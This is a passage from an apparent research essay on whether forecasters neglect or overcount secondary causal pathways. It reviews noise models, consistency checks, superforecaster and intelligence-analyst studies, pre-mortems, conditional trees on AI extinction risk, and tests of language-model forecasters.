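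Noise is a more serious alternative explanation when the only evidence of neglect is that a forecast is too low. In Fernbach and Darlow's study, predictions averaged 72% when people's other beliefs implied 81%. Noise that pulled answers towards 50%, with *d* at about 14.5%, would produce the same shortfall even if nobody forgot a cause. It should also have lowered diagnoses from 70% to about 64%, which didn't happen, but the comparison is rough because the beliefs used to calculate the right answers would also contain noise. A forecast that stays the same when a secondary pathway changes is therefore much better evidence of neglect than one that is merely too low.

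Neglect and overestimation can also affect the same person. A forecaster may give a pathway nothing until someone asks about it, and then give it too much. With *d* at 7.5%, a pathway with a true chance of 30% receives about 33% once she considers it, which is far better than leaving it out. A pathway with a true chance of 1% receives 8.4%, which is much worse than leaving it out. The two errors are equal when

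$$P = \frac{d}{1 + 2d}$$

or about 6.5% in this case. If noise is the only thing wrong with her judgement of a pathway, asking about it brings her closer to its true chance when that chance is above 6.5%, and takes her further away when it is below. With the noise that Costello and Watts found in judgements about the weather, the dividing line would be nearly 17%.

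## Tests for omitted pathways, and what they show in experienced forecasters

Suppose a forecaster gives a port a 10% chance of closing this winter, and the port stays open. This doesn't show whether she forgot a pathway, because a port with a 30% chance of closing usually stays open too. Researchers therefore compare her forecast with her answers to related questions, or with the answers of people who received a slightly different question. If the answers are inconsistent, she may have neglected a pathway, but her judgements may just be noisy, or she may have read the question differently from the researchers.

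### What each comparison can detect

The most direct test changes only how likely the outcome is under the less likely hypothesis, as Johnson and colleagues did with the snails. Suppose the port's dockworkers are electing a union leader. A moderate has a 70% chance of winning and a militant 30%, and the chance of a strike under the moderate is 10%. One group of forecasters reads that the chance under the militant is 20%, and another reads that it is 70%. The first group should forecast a 13% chance of a strike and the second 28%. People who think only about the moderate answer 10% in both groups.

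Noise would also shrink this 15-point difference, so researchers need a third group, for whom the moderate's figure rises by 50 points instead. That should raise forecasts by 35 points. Noise shrinks both differences by the same factor, so the first should still be about three sevenths of the second. A much smaller ratio suggests neglect, but it could also mean that people give the moderate more than the stated 70% chance, or that they think they are being asked what will happen in the most likely case. The test also needs invented figures, since researchers can't change what a real election would lead to.

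Researchers can use real questions if they ask separate groups for the whole and for the parts. One group judges the chance that the port will close this winter. A second group judges the chance that a strike will cause the first closure, a third judges the chance that a storm will, and a fourth judges the chance that anything else will. Say the answer for the whole is 20% and the answers for the parts are 13%, 9% and 8%, which add up to 30%. People who judged the whole may have forgotten about storms, but noise with *d* at 5% would produce the same 10-point gap. The gap might also arise if people overlooked the word "first", since the parts would then overlap.

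Splitting a pathway that nobody could forget would help to separate these explanations. Two groups could judge the chance that a strike before New Year causes the first closure and the chance that a strike after New Year does. If the gap grows by another 5 points, forgotten causes can't explain the increase.

The size of the gap can also be informative. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes two earlier experiments in which students forecast terrorism in general, terrorism by Al Qaeda, and terrorism by people unconnected with it. On average, the forecasts for the two parts added up to 2.4 times the forecast for the whole. The kind of noise Costello and Watts describe can make two parts add up to at most twice the whole, so something else was probably involved. But a few students with very low forecasts for the whole could have pushed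 up the average ratio.

Another test asks one person for the chance of each event and the chance that at least one will happen, then checks whether the answers are consistent. If she gives a strike 15% and a storm 10%, and thinks they are independent, the chance of at least one should be 23.5%. An answer of 19% looks like neglect, as it did when Fernbach and Darlow made the same kind of comparison, but noise could also produce it. If she believes the chances are 11.1% and 5.6%, which combine to 16%, noise with *d* at 5% would raise her three answers to 15%, 10% and 19.4%, even though she had forgotten nothing. The result also depends on the assumption of independence, since even 15% would be consistent if she thought storms happened only during strikes. And someone who has just judged the chance of a storm is unlikely to forget storms in the next question, so the test may prevent the neglect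 it is meant to detect.

Many forecasting tournaments ask people to explain their forecasts, which lets researchers count the pathways they mention. If 80 forecasters mention only a strike and give a port a 12% chance of closing, while 20 also mention storms and give it 20%, the 8-point difference may be the probability that the larger group missed by neglecting storms. But people who already expected a closure may have looked for more reasons to support their forecast, and some of the 80 may have considered storms and dismissed them. Others may have thought they were being asked only for their main reason. Noise in the forecasts would shrink the difference without changing how many pathways people mentioned.

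The simplest test compares a forecaster's answers to related questions and doesn't require a list of pathways. A port is at least as likely to close within a year as within six months, and a closure somewhere on the coast is at least as likely as a closure at that port. If the risk is steady, a 20% chance over six months implies 36% over a year, because 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. A forecaster who gives 20% for both periods has left out everything that could close the port in the second six months, unless she thinks the danger will have passed by then. She may also have ignored the dates.

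### Three months or six

Superforecasters are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The best-known group comes from tournaments sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. Thousands of people entered, and each year the organisers put the most accurate 2% into elite teams.

Barbara Mellers used a question about Syria to test whether forecasters paid attention to time, as Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe in *Superforecasting* (2015). Some forecasters judged the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime would fall within three months, and others judged the chance for six months. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%. Nobody saw both versions, so the superforecasters weren't just keeping their own answers consistent.

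If the risk is steady, a 15% chance over three months implies 28% over six, so the superforecasters' six-month answer of 24% is reasonable. The ordinary forecasters' 40% over three months implies 64% over six. Taken literally, their answers mean that the regime had a 40% chance of falling in the first three months but, if it survived, less than a 2% chance of falling in the next three.

Noise could produce both pairs of answers, but it would have to be much greater for the ordinary forecasters. If the risk was steady, the superforecasters' answers fit beliefs of about 11% and 21% with *d* at 5%. The ordinary forecasters' answers fit beliefs of about 5% and 9%, but only if *d* is 39%, which means misreading almost four memories in ten, whereas even the judgements about Irish weather required a *d* of only 25%.

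Kahneman had predicted that most people would ignore the period, replacing the hard question of timing with the easier one of whether the arguments for or against Assad's fall were stronger. Someone who does this gives the same answer for any period, even if they haven't overlooked a particular pathway. Their answer also needn't be too low. The ordinary forecasters' 40% for three months was probably too high, since Assad stayed in power until December 2024, though a single outcome can't prove this.

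This was also an extreme example. On the other questions that Mellers and her colleagues used, ordinary forecasters did adjust for the period or the size of the event, but too little. In a master class in Edge (2015), Tetlock describes the same difficulty with questions about Assad over six and twelve months, and compares it with the conjunction fallacy. In both cases, people seem to respond to how convincing a story is and forget how many possibilities the question covers.

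### Superforecasters and the less likely hypothesis

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and students several standard reasoning problems in two surveys. In one problem, an intercepted message with a known cipher and frequency came from either the Red Team or the Blue Team. Four records each showed how often one team used one of these features, and participants could look at two of the records. A pair of records helps only if it shows the same feature for both teams. Two of the six possible pairs do this, so people who chose at random would succeed 33% of the time.

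In another problem, a patient has an 80% chance of one disease and a 20% chance of another. One test is good at detecting the more likely disease, and another is good at detecting the less likely one. A doctor who treats whichever disease is more likely after the result would be right 88% of the time with the first test and 90% with the second. Choosing the first test is an example of congruence bias, a preference for tests that are likely to come out positive if the leading hypothesis is true.

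The second survey included problems about a person who tests positive for a disease. To solve them, participants had to consider the alternative hypothesis, that the person is healthy, and account for how often healthy people test positive.

| Problem | Superforecasters | Ordinary forecasters | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose records that compared the two teams | 41% | 36% | 32% |
| Chose the better medical test | 77% | 63% | 54% |
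| Solved a problem about breast cancer | 40% | 18% | 11% |
| Solved a problem about HIV | 78% | 49% | 44% |

Superforecasters did best on all four problems, but only 41% of them asked about both teams' habits. That result was only just distinguishable from chance, and the differences between the three groups on that problem could be due to chance. The problem tested what information people seek, the stage at which Hayes and colleagues think most neglect happens.

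The two disease problems need the same reasoning, but the HIV problem gives numbers of people and the cancer problem gives percentages. Ten of the 50 people who test positive have HIV, so the answer is 20%. The cancer answer, about 8%, takes more work to calculate, and only about half as many superforecasters found it as found the HIV answer. More superforecasters than students solved the cancer problem, but the superforecasters who got it wrong missed by 44 percentage points on average, almost as much as the students who got it wrong (47 points).

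These comparisons can't show what made the superforecasters better. Mellers and colleagues note that the superforecasters worked in teams, while the ordinary forecasters in the study worked alone and had no training in probability. The superforecasters also tended to be more intelligent and more open-minded than the average forecaster. No one in the surveys judged both a whole event and its parts.

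### Intelligence analysts with a complete list

Intelligence agencies teach their analysts a technique called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), which is meant to stop them from settling on one hypothesis too early. The analyst lists all the hypotheses, rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each one, and favours the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Mandel and colleagues tested 50 British analysts, half of whom had just learned ACH and had to use it. The analysts were professionals with an average of 14 months' experience.

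Participants read about a captive from an invented region with two friendly tribes and two hostile ones. They knew each tribe's size and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a particular language, were in each tribe. On one page, they gave the probability that the captive belonged to each tribe, then the probabilities that the captive was friendly and hostile.

The probabilities for the four tribes should have added up to 100%, but their total averaged 154% among analysts who didn't use ACH and 177% among those who did. Yet the same analysts' probabilities for "friendly" and "hostile" added up to 98% and 95% in the two groups. All four tribes were listed on the page, so nobody could have forgotten one.

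An analyst who answered 50% to every question would give the tribes a total of 200%, and "friendly" and "hostile" a total of 100%. If about half of the analysts without ACH had done this and the rest had been consistent, their average total for the tribes would have been close to 154%. Noise with *d* at 27% would produce the same figure. Under either explanation, the result supports the view that people overestimate listed possibilities, but it can't show whether analysts overlook unlisted ones.

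ACH didn't improve the analysts' judgements. Those who used it were slightly less accurate and less consistent, though the differences could be due to chance. They were much better at recognising which characteristics were useful evidence, but this didn't make their probabilities more accurate. The scoring method may be part of the reason, because it ignores evidence in a hypothesis's favour. A hypothesis with four strong points for it and one strong point against it scores worse than one with hardly any support and one weak point against it.

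Mandel and colleagues improved the answers by replacing each analyst's four figures with the closest set that added up to 100%. For example, 20%, 30%, 40% and 30% become 15%, 25%, 35% and 25%. This reduced the average error from 23 points to 15, and averaging all 50 analysts' adjusted figures reduced it to 9. *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, by Karvetski, Olson, Mandel and Twardy (2013), describes a method that also gives more weight to people whose answers are more consistent. This weighting had helped with general knowledge questions, but it didn't help with the analysts.

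The adjustment works only if the list is complete. If there had been a fifth tribe that nobody mentioned, making the other four add up to 100% would have given it a probability of zero. This omission would be harder to notice than an inconsistency, because the forecasts would still add up correctly.

Intelligence analysts' real forecasts are some evidence against belief digitization, the tendency to treat the leading hypothesis as certain. That tendency should make forecasts overconfident, but Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident, and that moving them further from 50% removed much of the error. However, analysts may soften their forecasts because they fear blame for a confident mistake, so underconfidence doesn't prove that they considered every hypothesis.

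### What forecasters write down

In *What do forecasting rationales reveal about thinking patterns of top geopolitical forecasters?*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used computer analysis to compare forecasters' explanations from several tournaments. The best forecasters referred more often to groups of similar past cases. Their explanations also scored higher for dialectical complexity, which means recognising conflicting points of view and trying to reconcile them.

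Neither measure counts causal pathways. Someone can discuss arguments on both sides of a single pathway at length and never mention another. But a count could also mislead, because forecasters may avoid neglect by comparing similar cases instead of listing pathways. If 20% of governments facing an armed revolt fell within a year, that figure includes those that fell through coups, defeats, assassinations and causes the forecaster has never thought of. A count would make a good forecaster who relied on that figure look neglectful if her explanation named only one pathway, or none.

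A single explanation may also leave out much of what a forecaster could have considered. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, studied this with language models, which can forecast the same event many times without remembering earlier attempts. They defined a crux as a factual question on which a model's forecasts disagree and whose answer could change the conclusion. For each of 59 college basketball games, a model wrote nine forecasts. Two forecasts revealed about four distinct cruxes, but all nine revealed 28, and the number was still rising. On 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the number levelled off at about five.

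The models were also bad at predicting their cruxes. For the basketball games, a model read all the scouting reports behind its forecasts and predicted where they would disagree. Its predictions matched the actual cruxes less often than a random shuffle would have. Many cruxes are disputed facts, such as how many turnovers a team had forced in an earlier game, rather than pathways, and most of the forecasts came from small models. But the results are still a good reason not to assume that a pathway missing from one explanation would be missing from the next.

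### Language models as forecasters

Repeated forecasts also let researchers measure noise directly, which is hard with people because they remember their previous answers. The first checks were simple. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), by Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, tests whether a model's forecasts for an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and whether its forecasts are consistent for quantities that can change in only one direction, such as the number of people who have ever climbed Mount Everest, which can't fall.

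*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) expanded the list to ten rules. One, close to the whole-and-parts test, requires the probability of P or Q to equal the probability of P plus the probability of Q without P. For the port, the probability of a closure from a strike or a storm must equal the probability of a strike closure plus the probability of a storm closure without a strike. Another rule applies the law of total probability, so it would catch a model that ignored what followed from the less likely hypothesis.

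The tests allowed for some noise by counting an inconsistency as a failure only if it was at least as large as that between forecasts of 50% and 60% for two rival parties. More consistent models were also more accurate on average, and for some rules the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9. But making a model satisfy particular rules didn't make it satisfy the others or make its forecasts more accurate.

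Those models date from 2024. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, with access to news searches. For each question they generated its opposite, a complete set of three or more alternatives, and a series of narrower and broader versions. The model forecast each one separately. Its average squared error was 0.047 for opposites and 0.224 for complete sets. If these figures measure how far the probabilities were from adding up to 100%, the typical gap was about 22 percentage points for opposites and 47 for complete sets.

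The model did much better on pairs of narrower and broader events, where its violations averaged less than 2 points. But this test is easier to pass, because the broader event only has to be rated at least as likely as the narrower one. The ordinary forecasters who gave Assad's fall 40% and 41% would also pass.

Squared error treats totals above and below 100% alike, so it can't show whether GPT-5.1 overestimated the listed alternatives or neglected some of them. Averaging ten runs reduced violations of the rules about opposites and complete sets by only 42%. If every violation had come from random differences between runs, averaging should have removed about 90% of the squared error, or about two thirds of the average distance from 100%. Much of the inconsistency therefore persists from run to run, which could be due to neglect or to a stable pull towards 50%.

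Yuan and colleagues then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts for related questions together, using GPT-5.1's reasoning on all of them. This removed 82% to 90% of the violations and improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecasts and outcomes, by 9.3%. Without the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%. One possible explanation is that GPT-5.1's reasoning includes a consideration on one question but omits it on another, which would be a form of neglect. They didn't examine whether the missing considerations were causal pathways.

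Models can be quite accurate despite these problems. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.059 for the best AI on questions from prediction markets, compared with 0.039 for superforecasters (lower is better). Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in this comparison.

### Whether skill removes the error

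Skill seems to reduce these errors without removing them. The evidence is strongest for attention to time and for problems that state the probabilities. It is weak for neglect of pathways in real forecasts, because the superforecasters' tests didn't vary what followed from a less likely hypothesis or compare a whole with its parts. The analysts' test did compare wholes with parts, but it listed every possibility for them.

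The kind of experience may matter. Mental health practitioners and hospital physicians made clear errors in their own fields, and self-reported investing experience made no measurable difference to forecasts of asset prices. Superforecasters had years of practice at giving probabilities and got feedback on their accuracy. The existing comparisons don't show whether this practice, their training, their teams or their ability explains the results.

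Superforecasters could also be more prone to the opposite error. They are unusually open-minded, and in Tetlock's scenario exercises the more open-minded experts inflated their probabilities most. An experiment could use a few hundred questions that resolve within months, asking one group of superforecasters for the probability of each whole event and another group for the probabilities of its parts. Comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would show whether the forecasts for the wholes were too low or those for the parts too high.

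## Whether asking for more pathways makes forecasts more accurate

Psychologists, intelligence agencies and business consultants have devised several ways to ask forecasters for secondary pathways they might otherwise leave out. Most of these methods change people's judgements, their confidence or the number of reasons they give, but researchers have rarely compared the resulting forecasts with what happened. The evidence of improved accuracy is better for adjustments made after forecasting, such as making a set of probabilities consistent or averaging several people's forecasts.

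### Explaining a different outcome

After people explain how an imagined outcome could happen, they tend to think it more likely. Psychologists call this the explanation bias, and the usual remedy is to have them explain a different outcome too. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested how this remedy works.

In their first study, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, along with each man's answers to a test of risk-taking. Some students then explained one or two of the following: why risk-takers might make better firefighters, why they might make worse ones, and why risk-taking might make no difference. Others explained nothing. All of them then estimated the correlation between risk-taking and success, from −1 to 1. The average estimate was 0.65 among students who explained only a positive relationship, −0.17 among those who explained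 only a negative one, and 0.32 among those who explained nothing. Among students who explained two relationships, the average was between 0.26 and 0.33, whichever two they explained.

The second explanation therefore undid the effect of the first. It didn't make people consider more possibilities than they would have if they hadn't explained anything. When students justified their estimates, those who had explained two relationships mentioned an average of 1.58 relationships, those who had explained none mentioned 1.55, and those who had explained only one mentioned 1.29. Their confidence hardly differed. The method looks most useful for someone who has already written a persuasive story about the leading hypothesis.

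The second study involved 548 students and a football game between two invented schools, Norwood and Medway. Students who explained a big win for Medway became more confident that Medway would win, but most of this effect disappeared if they then explained a narrow win for Medway. This result is awkward for anyone who wants to use the method against neglect, because a big win and a narrow win are both ways for Medway to win. A forecaster who had overlooked one of them should raise her forecast when she thinks of it, but these students lowered theirs. The exercise seems to weaken people's faith in a single story rather than lead them to add up the chances of several. Hirt and Markman found in a third study that it works only if the second outcome seems plausible.

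Neither of the first two studies had a real outcome to compare with the students' judgements. In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff used general-knowledge questions, which have right answers. They asked people to write down every reason they could think of for and against each of two possible answers before saying how sure they were. Hirt and Markman count this among the methods that have reduced overconfidence, and so improved calibration. But choosing between two answers to a factual question doesn't require anyone to think of a new causal pathway.

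Considering every outcome can also make people more overconfident. In *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?*, Hu and Simmons (2019) asked people to predict sports results or other people's preferences, and had some of them give a probability for each possible outcome. Across ten studies, giving these probabilities usually increased overconfidence, apparently because it reinforced what people already believed. Hu and Simmons had expected it to reduce overconfidence, as earlier research suggested.

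### Imagining that the forecast has failed

In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the exercise to get people to voice doubts about a plan before they carry it out. A forecaster can use it by imagining that an event she thinks unlikely has happened.

Much of the premortem's reputation rests on an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). They found that people gave about 30% more reasons for an outcome when they imagined that it had certainly happened than when they imagined that it might happen. Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers didn't assess the quality of those reasons. Klein nevertheless described the result in 2007 as a 30% increase in people's ability to identify reasons correctly. The extra reasons could be pathways that people would otherwise have missed,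 but they could also be the same pathway described in more ways, or very unlikely pathways.

Later tests have mostly measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured it in 178 students who assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020) write in *Premortem* that there have been few controlled, randomised experiments on ways of evaluating plans.

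In *Problems with Premortems*, Gandhi (2021) describes a larger set of studies that she ran with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer on a total of 2,345 participants. In two of the studies, people predicted NBA playoff results or made fantasy football predictions, with money at stake. Some then did a pre-mortem, in which they imagined doing badly and listed at least two reasons, while others imagined doing well. The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather. It did not make them more likely to do further research or change their predictions.

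Gandhi treats blaming the weather as an unwanted side effect, because people who blame it may not try to improve. But for a forecaster, the weather may be the sort of pathway that a plan leaves out. Scoring the basketball and football predictions would have shown whether these reasons made them more accurate, but Gandhi reports only confidence, reasons and actions. Lowering confidence improves a forecast only if the forecaster was overconfident and the reduction is the right size.

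### Turning a prediction into a diagnosis

In a pre-mortem, people reason backwards from an outcome to its causes. *Neglect of Alternative Causes in Predictive but Not Diagnostic Reasoning* reports that people consider other causes when they reason in this direction, and suggests that presenting a problem as a diagnosis could therefore reduce bias.

A forecaster could do this in three steps. Suppose she thinks there is a 12% chance that a strike will close a port this winter. She then imagines that the port has closed and asks how likely it is that a strike was the cause. If her answer is 60%, strikes make up 60% of the total risk, so

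$$P(\text{closure}) = \frac{P(\text{closure caused by a strike})}{P(\text{strike was the cause}\,|\,\text{closure})} = \frac{0.12}{0.60} = 0.20$$

The other 8 points come from causes she hasn't had to name. But the total depends heavily on her second judgement. If she attributes 80% of closures to strikes, it falls to 15%, and if she attributes 40% to them, it rises to 30%.

People can easily get that share wrong. In the car experiment, students blamed the battery for 26% of failures when they saw the full diagram and 43% when they saw the shortened one. If a flat battery stops a car on 2.6% of mornings, a share of 26% implies that the car fails to start on 10% of mornings. A share of 43% implies 6%, a forecast that would still leave out the forgotten causes.

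People also make errors in diagnosis. If someone has a fever that several kinds of mosquito can cause, learning that one kind has bitten them should make bites from the others less likely, because that bite can explain the fever. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) note in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence* that people adjust in this direction, but by less than they should. Turning a prediction into a diagnosis is a reasonable idea based on good experiments, but those experiments compared two kinds of question and didn't test whether forecasters who do the conversion are more accurate.

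### Listing hypotheses and splitting a forecast into parts

The trial of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) with British analysts found no gain in accuracy, but it had only about 25 analysts in each group and could have missed a modest gain. The trial is evidence against using ACH to weigh known hypotheses, but it doesn't show whether ACH helps analysts think of new ones, because the researchers supplied all four hypotheses.

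Another method, decomposition, is to split a forecast into parts, judge each part and combine them with a formula. If the parts are rival explanations, the formula is the law of total probability. This counters belief digitization because the formula gives the less likely explanation its proper weight even if the forecaster wouldn't. In the experiment on the US stock market, people's forecasts were 7 points lower than their own probabilities implied, and using the formula could have corrected this. But the government and its policies were invented, so nobody can say whether the higher figure would have been more accurate.

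For causes that can each produce the outcome, the noisy-OR has a version with a place for forgotten ones. If causes 1 to *n* are present and have strengths *v*₁ to *v*ₙ, then

$$P(\text{effect}) = 1 - (1 - \lambda)(1 - v_1)(1 - v_2)\cdots(1 - v_n)$$

where λ is the chance that the effect occurs when every listed cause is absent. Cruz and colleagues compare λ to a residual category. If two known problems each have a 10% chance of closing a port, a forecaster who leaves λ out gets 19%, and one who sets it to 5% gets 23%. The formula also assumes that the causes don't strengthen one another. If a strike leaves nobody to clear up after a storm, the two together are more dangerous than it implies.

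Both formulas guarantee that the forecaster uses every part she has judged. They don't improve her judgements of the parts, and a longer list gives her more chances to get one wrong.

### When a longer list makes the forecast worse

Suppose a forecaster knows that a strike has a 10% chance of being the first thing to close a port this winter. She then adds three minor pathways: a storm, a cyberattack and a collision at the harbour entrance. Only one event can close the port first, so she can add the chances without double counting.

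The minor pathways have chances of 2%, 1% and 1% in one case, and 4%, 3% and 2% in the other. The table shows her forecast if she ignores them, judges them correctly, or puts each of them 2 points too high. In the last row, she replaces them with a single entry for "anything else" and puts that 2 points too high.

| Forecast | Minor pathways total 4% | Minor pathways total 9% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 14% | 19% |
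| Strike only | 10% | 10% |
| All three added, judged correctly | 14% | 19% |
| All three added, each 2 points too high | 20% | 25% |
| One entry for "anything else", 2 points too high | 16% | 21% |

When the minor pathways total 4%, listing them turns a forecast that is 4 points too low into one that is 6 points too high. When they total 9%, the same inflation leaves her forecast closer to the truth than ignoring them would. If she has judged the strike correctly, adding pathways makes the forecast worse whenever their average inflation exceeds their average true chance, which here means whenever their true chances average less than 2%.

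The single entry does better than the inflated list in both cases because she makes the 2-point error only once. This suggests naming pathways that could matter individually and grouping the rest. But the benefit disappears if she discounts the group as heavily as people discounted "all other problems" in the car experiment. If she gives the group no probability, she is back to forecasting from the strike alone.

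These errors are hard to detect in forecasting results. On average, a forecast that is wrong by 9 percentage points adds only 0.0081 (0.09²) to the Brier score, and an error of 4 points adds 0.0016. Researchers need a great many resolved questions to distinguish such small differences from luck, so a method could correct a serious omission without visibly improving scores in a small trial.

### Conditional trees

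The Forecasting Research Institute has used interviews to find out which future events would change people's forecasts. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) applied this method to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk for about an hour each.

Each interviewee first gave their own probability of extinction. They then suggested events, usually for three successive dates, that had at least a 10% chance of happening and would substantially change that probability. For each event, they gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. These answers form a tree whose branches show how the forecast would change as events unfold. The researchers turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise rules for deciding the answer.

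Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these forecasts to help choose 13 questions for closer study. The researchers measured each question's value of information, which is how much a forecaster expects the answer to change her forecast, as a percentage of the maximum possible. A question that would settle the matter completely scores 100%.

Suppose a forecaster gives a port a 10% chance of closing. She thinks dockworkers have a 50% chance of rejecting a pay offer, and that the port has an 18% chance of closing if they do and 2% if they don't. Her uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 0.469 bits. Learning how the dockworkers voted would reduce it to 0.411 bits on average, or by about 12%. Now suppose a cyberattack has a 1% chance of happening but would raise the chance of closure to 60%. Learning whether it will happen would reduce her uncertainty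 by only about 2% on average.

Among questions due for an answer by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as popular questions about AI on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but that difference could have been due to chance. The averages also depend on very few people. McCaslin and colleagues report that many questions scored high because of one person's strong opinion, and that every question had at least one forecaster who learned little or nothing from it.

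The score measures how much forecasters expect to change their minds, which isn't the same as accuracy. Someone with a mistaken theory of AI risk can expect to learn a lot from an irrelevant event. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, once the first questions resolve in 2030, whether people change their forecasts as they expected to.

Conditional trees also aren't designed to find less likely pathways. The 10% minimum excludes many of them, and the value of information is low for most of the rest, as it was for the cyberattack. By default, each interview followed one plausible path of growing danger, so any variety came mainly from interviewing 24 people. The indicators also didn't have to be causes.

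A more directly useful check in the survey compared forecasters' probabilities and prompted them to revise any that conflicted. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 30% chance, and that the outcome would have a 50% chance if the event happened, her overall forecast for the outcome can't be below 15%. The check can reveal that a forecast is too low to account for even one of the forecaster's own pathways, although it doesn't show which figure is wrong.

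### Prompts for language models

With language models, researchers can test many methods on the same questions. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) added different instructions to 100 questions that resolved in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. They tested 37 instructions on four models and compared them with a plain request for a probability. In a second study, they tested 18 longer prompts on the same four models and two others.

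In the table, a negative number means that the instruction improved the Brier score.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Imagine looking back on the outcome (pre-mortem) | −0.008 |
| Break the forecast down by time | −0.008 |
| Imagine different scenarios | −0.007 |
| Break the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Start from a prior probability and update it | +0.030 |
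| Propose several answers, evaluate them and select one | +0.033 |
| Scenarios and pre-mortem together (second study) | +0.004 |
| Give new odds assuming that each of two or three related statements is true (second study) | +0.023 |

In the main analysis, only the three largest changes were distinguishable from chance, and all three made the forecasts worse. A simpler analysis also favoured starting from the frequency of similar events. The pre-mortem's measured improvement was 0.008, about what a forecaster would gain by completely correcting a 9-point omission. The margin of error was about 0.011 either way, so the study can't show whether the pre-mortem produces a worthwhile gain or none.

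The prompt about related statements, written by superforecasters, resembles a conditional tree with some of the numbers missing. The model is told to estimate the probability of the outcome if each statement is true, but not how likely the statement is or the probability of the outcome if it is false. The law of total probability requires both. Forecasts with this prompt averaged 50%, while each model's average across all the prompts in the second study was below 45%, possibly because the models came up with events that would make the outcome more likely without allowing for the chance that those events wouldn't happen.

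All six models date from 2024, and none did well on these questions. Their average Brier scores ranged from about 0.21 to 0.23, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25. Newer models may respond differently, especially when they can search for evidence about the pathways they list.

Models are bad at predicting their own cruxes, so comparing several complete forecasts may be a better way to find considerations than writing a list in advance. Reber and colleagues compared finished forecasts of basketball games. Five forecasts of a game were enough to find 61% of the cruxes they found with nine, and seven were enough to find 83%. They didn't test whether seeing these cruxes makes a model more accurate.

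CruxBench is a 2026 benchmark in which a model names a question and earns points according to how far the answer moves a prediction market. Its score resembles the one for conditional trees, but uses actual changes in the forecast instead of expected ones. The best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for a method that picked a moment at random. Models can therefore identify only a little of what will matter.

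### Correcting the numbers afterwards

Correcting inconsistent forecasts has stronger support, and part of the benefit is a mathematical certainty. Suppose a forecaster gives probabilities to K outcomes, exactly one of which must happen, and her figures add up to S instead of 1. Subtract the same amount, (S − 1)/K, from each figure. As long as none becomes negative, the sum of her squared errors falls by

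$$\frac{(S - 1)^2}{K}$$

whichever outcome occurs. With four outcomes at 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, S is 1.2 and the reduction is 0.01. If the third outcome happens, for example, her squared errors add up to 0.58 before the correction and 0.57 after it. This helps to explain why the same kind of adjustment made the British analysts more accurate.

The guarantee applies to the forecasts' combined error, so any single forecast can still get worse. Suppose forecasters give a port a 20% chance of closing but give the separate causes 13%, 9% and 8%, which add up to 30%. The smallest adjustment that makes the figures agree raises the forecast of closure to 22.5% and lowers the forecast for each cause by 2.5 points. The total squared error is certain to fall, but the forecast of closure improves on average only if the true chance is above 21.25%. The correction changes all four figures by the same amount,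 regardless of which ones are wrong.

Yuan and colleagues trained a model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. It improved the forecasts much more when its input included the reasoning behind them, so reconsidering related forecasts together may help more than adjusting the numbers.

Averaging several people's forecasts also made the analysts' answers more accurate, but it can't add a pathway that everyone has forgotten, and it only partly corrects for one that most have forgotten. If 80 forecasters consider only a strike and give the port a 12% chance of closing, while 20 also consider storms and give it 20%, the average is 13.6%, which is still 6.4 percentage points too low if the 20 are right. If the forecasters shared their reasons before revising, as experts do in the IDEA protocol, the 80 would hear about the storms, but they could then give storms too much weight.

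## Whether models of AI catastrophe miss pathways or overcount them

There is no record of past catastrophes from advanced AI, so people usually forecast one by building a risk model. They break the catastrophe into conditions or events, give each a probability, and combine the probabilities. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes the two basic designs. In a conjunctive model, every condition must hold, so the catastrophe can be no more likely than the least likely condition. In a disjunctive model, any one condition is enough, so the catastrophe is at least as likely as the most likely condition.

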